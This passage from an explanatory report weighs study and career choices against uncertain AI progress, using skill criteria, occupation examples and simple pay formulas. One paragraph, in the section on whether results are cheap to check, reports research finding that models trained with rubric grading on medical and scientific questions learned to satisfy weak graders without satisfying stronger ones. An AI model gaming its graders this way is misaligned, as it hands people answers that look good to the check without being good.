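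Some students have already dropped out. *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* (Landymore) describes one who was afraid she might not be alive to graduate. A student who takes that danger seriously can still ask how likely it is before graduation, and what leaving would achieve. Leaving to work on reducing the danger is a different decision from leaving because nothing seems worth finishing.

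In *How do I plan my life*, a 2025 online discussion, a student was considering dropping out because of AI. One commenter strongly discouraged this for almost anyone who wants to do a lot of good and has no excellent alternative. The commenter also argued that a degree may become more useful as a signal to employers, because AI will make it harder to tell applicants apart by testing their work. This is a guess, and employers could use supervised tests instead, but it is one way that part of a degree's value could hold up or even grow as AI improves.

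Students who have already started have a stronger case for staying the closer they are to finishing. This table applies the formula to the remaining years of the six-year training and assumes that the extra pay still exists when the student decides.

| Years of training left | Leave only if the hazard rate is above |
|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 1 | 63% |

For a student with two years left, even the fastest of the three scenarios, at 25% a year, does not justify leaving for financial reasons. A very good job offer could change that, because it raises the cost of staying. If the university allows a leave of absence, the student can try the job for a year and keep the option of coming back.

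## Choosing skills when the forecast is uncertain

Nobody knows which forecast of AI progress is right, so when people decide what to learn, it helps to know which skills would keep their value under several forecasts.

### Todd's four criteria

Benjamin Todd proposes four criteria in 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025). A skill is more likely to gain value if it is hard for AI, complements AI, produces something people would buy much more of, or is hard for others to learn. He looks for skills that meet at least two of these criteria, and ideally all four.

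Meeting only one or two of these conditions may not be enough for pay to rise quickly. A Neapolitan tailor does work that AI can't easily copy, but better AI doesn't make the tailor more useful. Todd therefore expects the tailor's pay to rise only about as fast as average incomes. AI is also unlikely to replace waiters in expensive restaurants soon, but many people could learn the job, which holds down pay.

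A formula from Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, shows what it means for a skill to complement AI. Suppose a firm produces reports with software and analysts, and neither is much use without the other:

reports = 2 × A × H ÷ (A + H)

where A is the amount of software and H the amount of analysts' work. With 10 units of each, the firm produces 10 reports. If AI makes the software twice as effective, A becomes 20 and output rises to 13.3. One more unit of analysts' work would have added about 0.5 reports before, and now adds almost 0.9, so the firm has a reason to pay analysts more. In a second version of the formula, software can easily replace analysts. The same improvement raises output further, to 14.8 reports, but an extra unit of analysts' work still adds only about 0.54.

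AI can also make a skill easier for other people to learn. London taxi drivers once had to memorise the city's streets, but Uber drivers can follow directions on a phone. Todd told 80,000 Hours in May 2026 that drivers' pay had fallen by about 20% while their number had tripled. Steele and Cruz cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on the general pattern. Wages fall when machines take over the expert parts of a job, because more people can do it, and rise when machines take over the simple parts, because fewer people qualify.

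Researchers disagree widely about which jobs are hard for AI. Steele and Cruz compared seven sets of estimates, including their own. The job most exposed to AI was telemarketer in a 2017 estimate, wastewater treatment operator in a 2020 one, and genetic counsellor in a 2021 one. Their own estimate uses records of what people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do, but they had to assume how much of each task AI could take over.

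In an average of five estimates of AI exposure, healthcare practice, which includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, had the most occupations with above-median pay and low exposure. Skilled jobs that don't need a bachelor's degree, such as plumber and dental hygienist, also did well. But three of the five estimates predate ChatGPT, and averaging can't remove errors the estimates share.

### Persuasion, once thought safe

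The 2017 estimate, by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, treated persuasion, negotiation and caring for others as obstacles to automation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

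AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to similar speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. All of this took place in text, so the results apply more directly to someone who sells by email than to someone who meets clients in person. Still, a skill that seemed distinctively human proved vulnerable when the work moved to a medium that suits AI.

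### Are results cheap to check?

Another way to judge a skill is by how people check whether the work is good. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on which answers are good and can rank them by quality, and a check takes seconds, measures quality accurately and can run on many answers at once. A sudoku comes close to this ideal, but a new diet doesn't, because it takes years to find out whether it improves people's health.

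In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument about jobs and adds that AI needs to be able to practise, which means restarting a task, attempting it many times efficiently and receiving an automatic score. This helps explain why robots lag behind. Anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt properly, but a real robot cannot fold millions of shirts a day.

Results from 2026 support the argument, since AI did exceptionally well in mathematics and programming, where programs can check much of the work. Translation is a counterexample, because no simple program can check whether a translation reads well, yet AI learned to translate from the huge amount of text people had written. Karpathy allows for this kind of learning but considers it weaker.

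Developers are also extending reinforcement learning to work that is hard to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of such methods, describes training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another AI model uses to grade each answer. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way on medical and scientific questions learned to satisfy weak graders without satisfying stronger ones. Stronger graders reduced the problem, but judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the answers from before the training.

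If the results of a skill are easy to check, that is therefore a good warning that AI may soon master it. Results that are hard to check are only weak evidence that a skill is safe, so the argument is more useful for deciding which skills to avoid than which to learn.

### Work that people want a person to do

Customers may prefer a person even when AI can do the work equally well. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects such work to grow as automation makes other goods cheap and people spend more on things whose value depends on who provides them. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality, which he says together employ nearly 50 million Americans.

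Imas and a colleague tested part of this idea by asking people to bid for art prints. People valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21% more. Spending patterns are also consistent with the idea. Overall, the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

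In a reply to Imas, the economist Philip Trammell points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but spend almost none of their income on human performers. He attributes this to inventors continually creating other things to buy, which AI could do even faster. Todd gives the example of weddings, where most people would prefer live musicians but choose a recording because it is cheaper. A preference for people protects a job only if customers will pay the extra cost. The art experiment does not show how many customers would pay extra for a human teacher or nurse.

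### How skills fare in three cases

The table gives rough judgements about each type of skill. The rapid-progress column covers only the years before AI and robots can do nearly all work. After that, no skill would be a reliable source of pay.

| Skill type | Plateau | Slowdown | Continued rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine desk work | Shrinks slowly as employers adopt today's AI | Shrinks faster | Mostly disappears | A bet on a plateau and slow adoption |
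| Checking and directing AI | Useful for years, because AI keeps making similar mistakes | Gains value | Gains value, then falls as AI checks itself | A good addition to another skill |
| Management and judgement | Holds up | Holds up, with fewer junior jobs to learn in | Depends on whether people must make the decisions | Strong in two cases |
| Care and other relational work | Holds up | Holds up | Holds up if customers still pay for a person | Holds up in all three, often at modest pay |
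| Skilled physical work | Holds up | Holds up | Holds up until good robots are plentiful | Holds up in all three, for a limited time |
| Deep technical expertise | Holds up | Valuable near the top of the field | May peak early, then fall quickly | Mostly a bet against rapid progress |

The estimate earlier in this report was a 45% chance that AI progress will stay about as fast as before or speed up. A skill that would lose its value only in that case could therefore still have up to a 45% chance of losing it.

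Todd and Imas disagree about the skill of directing AI. Todd advises learning to use AI to solve real problems, because people who can direct it will be able to do much more. Imas thinks jobs monitoring AI will be temporary. The writer Scott Young uses the economist Tyler Cowen's account of chess to explain how both could be right. For a time, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Later, programs became so strong that human advice made their play worse. Learning to direct AI takes much less time than a degree, so it can be worthwhile even if the advantage lasts only a few years.

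### Four occupations

The best choice also depends on what each person earns now. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025. Its May 2024 medians were about $62,000 for electricians, $59,000 for interpreters and translators, and at least $239,000 for doctors.

The software developer has high pay but works in a field where AI can practise easily. The Bureau expects employment of developers and software testers to grow 10% between 2025 and 2035. Todd says AI agents now write so much code that reviewing it has become the bottleneck, which makes good reviewers more valuable. But automated tests also help AI review code, so this advantage may not last. An employed developer has little reason to leave now, but can move towards deciding what to build, working with users and taking responsibility for systems where mistakes have serious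 consequences. Todd thinks spending a month or two learning to code may have become more worthwhile for beginners, and spending years on it less so.

The translator is in the weakest position of the four, because AI already does much of the central task cheaply. In 2025 Todd cited an analysis that found AI had reduced demand for translators, although their total employment was still rising. The safer work is probably in courts, hospitals and contracts, where someone has to be accountable for errors. A translator could also use the language in another job, such as sales or social work, and would lose less pay by changing occupation than a developer would.

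Electrical work is hard for AI, takes time to learn and is in demand from AI companies. Todd says electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises. But data-centre work depends on continued investment in AI. If a plateau or a financial crash ended the building boom, those electricians would have to compete for ordinary work. Electricians who can also wire homes, hospitals and factories don't depend on the boom continuing.

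The medical student is training for work that combines physical skill, patient contact and legal responsibility. Todd expects healthcare workers to spend less time on diagnosis and more on treatment, with steady pay that may grow more slowly. Nurses using AI could take over some of doctors' work, which might help nurses' pay and hurt doctors' unless licensing rules prevent it. The student doesn't have to choose a specialty immediately, and can later favour one with many procedures or long relationships with patients. The main drawback is the length of the training.

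### Why not simply become a plumber?

Todd thinks a student who is worried about office jobs but could work in consulting has little reason to follow the common advice to learn a trade, because office jobs still pay much more. Even if office pay falls and plumbers' pay rises, office jobs may continue to pay more for a long time. He suggests that the student look first for office work that involves social skills, management or messy problems. For someone already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks the case for the trade is stronger than it used to be.

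The pay of developers and electricians shows how long this could take. If developers' pay falls 3% a year and electricians' pay rises 3%, the two meet after

ln(136 ÷ 62) ÷ ln(1.03 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 13 years

If developers' pay instead falls 10% a year and electricians' pay rises 5%, the two will be equal after about five years. The comparison favours office work too much because median pay counts only people with jobs. A graduate who can't find a first job as a developer gains nothing from the high median. Apprentices in a trade also usually earn money while they learn.

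Progress in robotics determines how long a trade stays safe from automation. Robots still fail at most real household tasks, and the internet holds far less data about physical movement than about language. Factories would also need time to build enough robots. Todd estimates that automating all manual jobs would take about a billion robots, while factories currently make millions a year. If factories made 2 million suitable robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would have built a billion after about nine years.

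AI could affect the trades earlier. Owners would use the first capable robots where they save the most money, which might include well-paid trades. AI could also guide a less skilled worker through a repair by phone, as navigation apps did for drivers. And if many office workers retrained as plumbers and electricians, the competition would lower pay even without robots.

### Precautions that do not depend on the forecast

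Nobody has properly tested this advice. Todd, Wei, Karpathy and Imas offer arguments and examples, but none of them checked whether people who took the advice ended up better off. About ten years before Todd's article, 80,000 Hours told readers to learn programming and data science, just before demand for both grew rapidly. Todd now calls the outlook for those skills uncertain. One successful recommendation is weak evidence for the method, and a proper test would need to track people's careers for years while AI kept changing.

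Savings help whichever forecast is right, because they give someone time to retrain or look for work. A person who saves 15% of their take-home pay needs 34 months to build up six months of expenses, while one who saves 30% needs 14. Todd also expects AI to make owning capital matter more relative to working, so long-term investments might gain value as pay falls. But a worker at an AI company who puts all their savings into AI shares could lose both their job and their savings in the same crash.

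When people learn in short cycles, less time is lost to a wrong choice. A person can study a skill for a few weeks or months, use it on a real project and check how well the latest AI does the same work before studying further. Young doubts that anyone can learn "critical thinking" separately from a subject, but he notes that some knowledge is more widely useful. Calculus, for example, is useful in more jobs than dishwasher repair.

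Contacts in several companies and fields can help someone notice changes in hiring early and find work elsewhere. These relationships are easier to build before a layoff than after one.

In July 2026, Todd recommended an "ABZ" plan on SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*. Plan A is the option a person most wants to try, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a fallback if both fail. For the translator, plan A might be court interpreting, plan B a sales job that uses the second language, and plan Z six months of savings and a temporary job while retraining.
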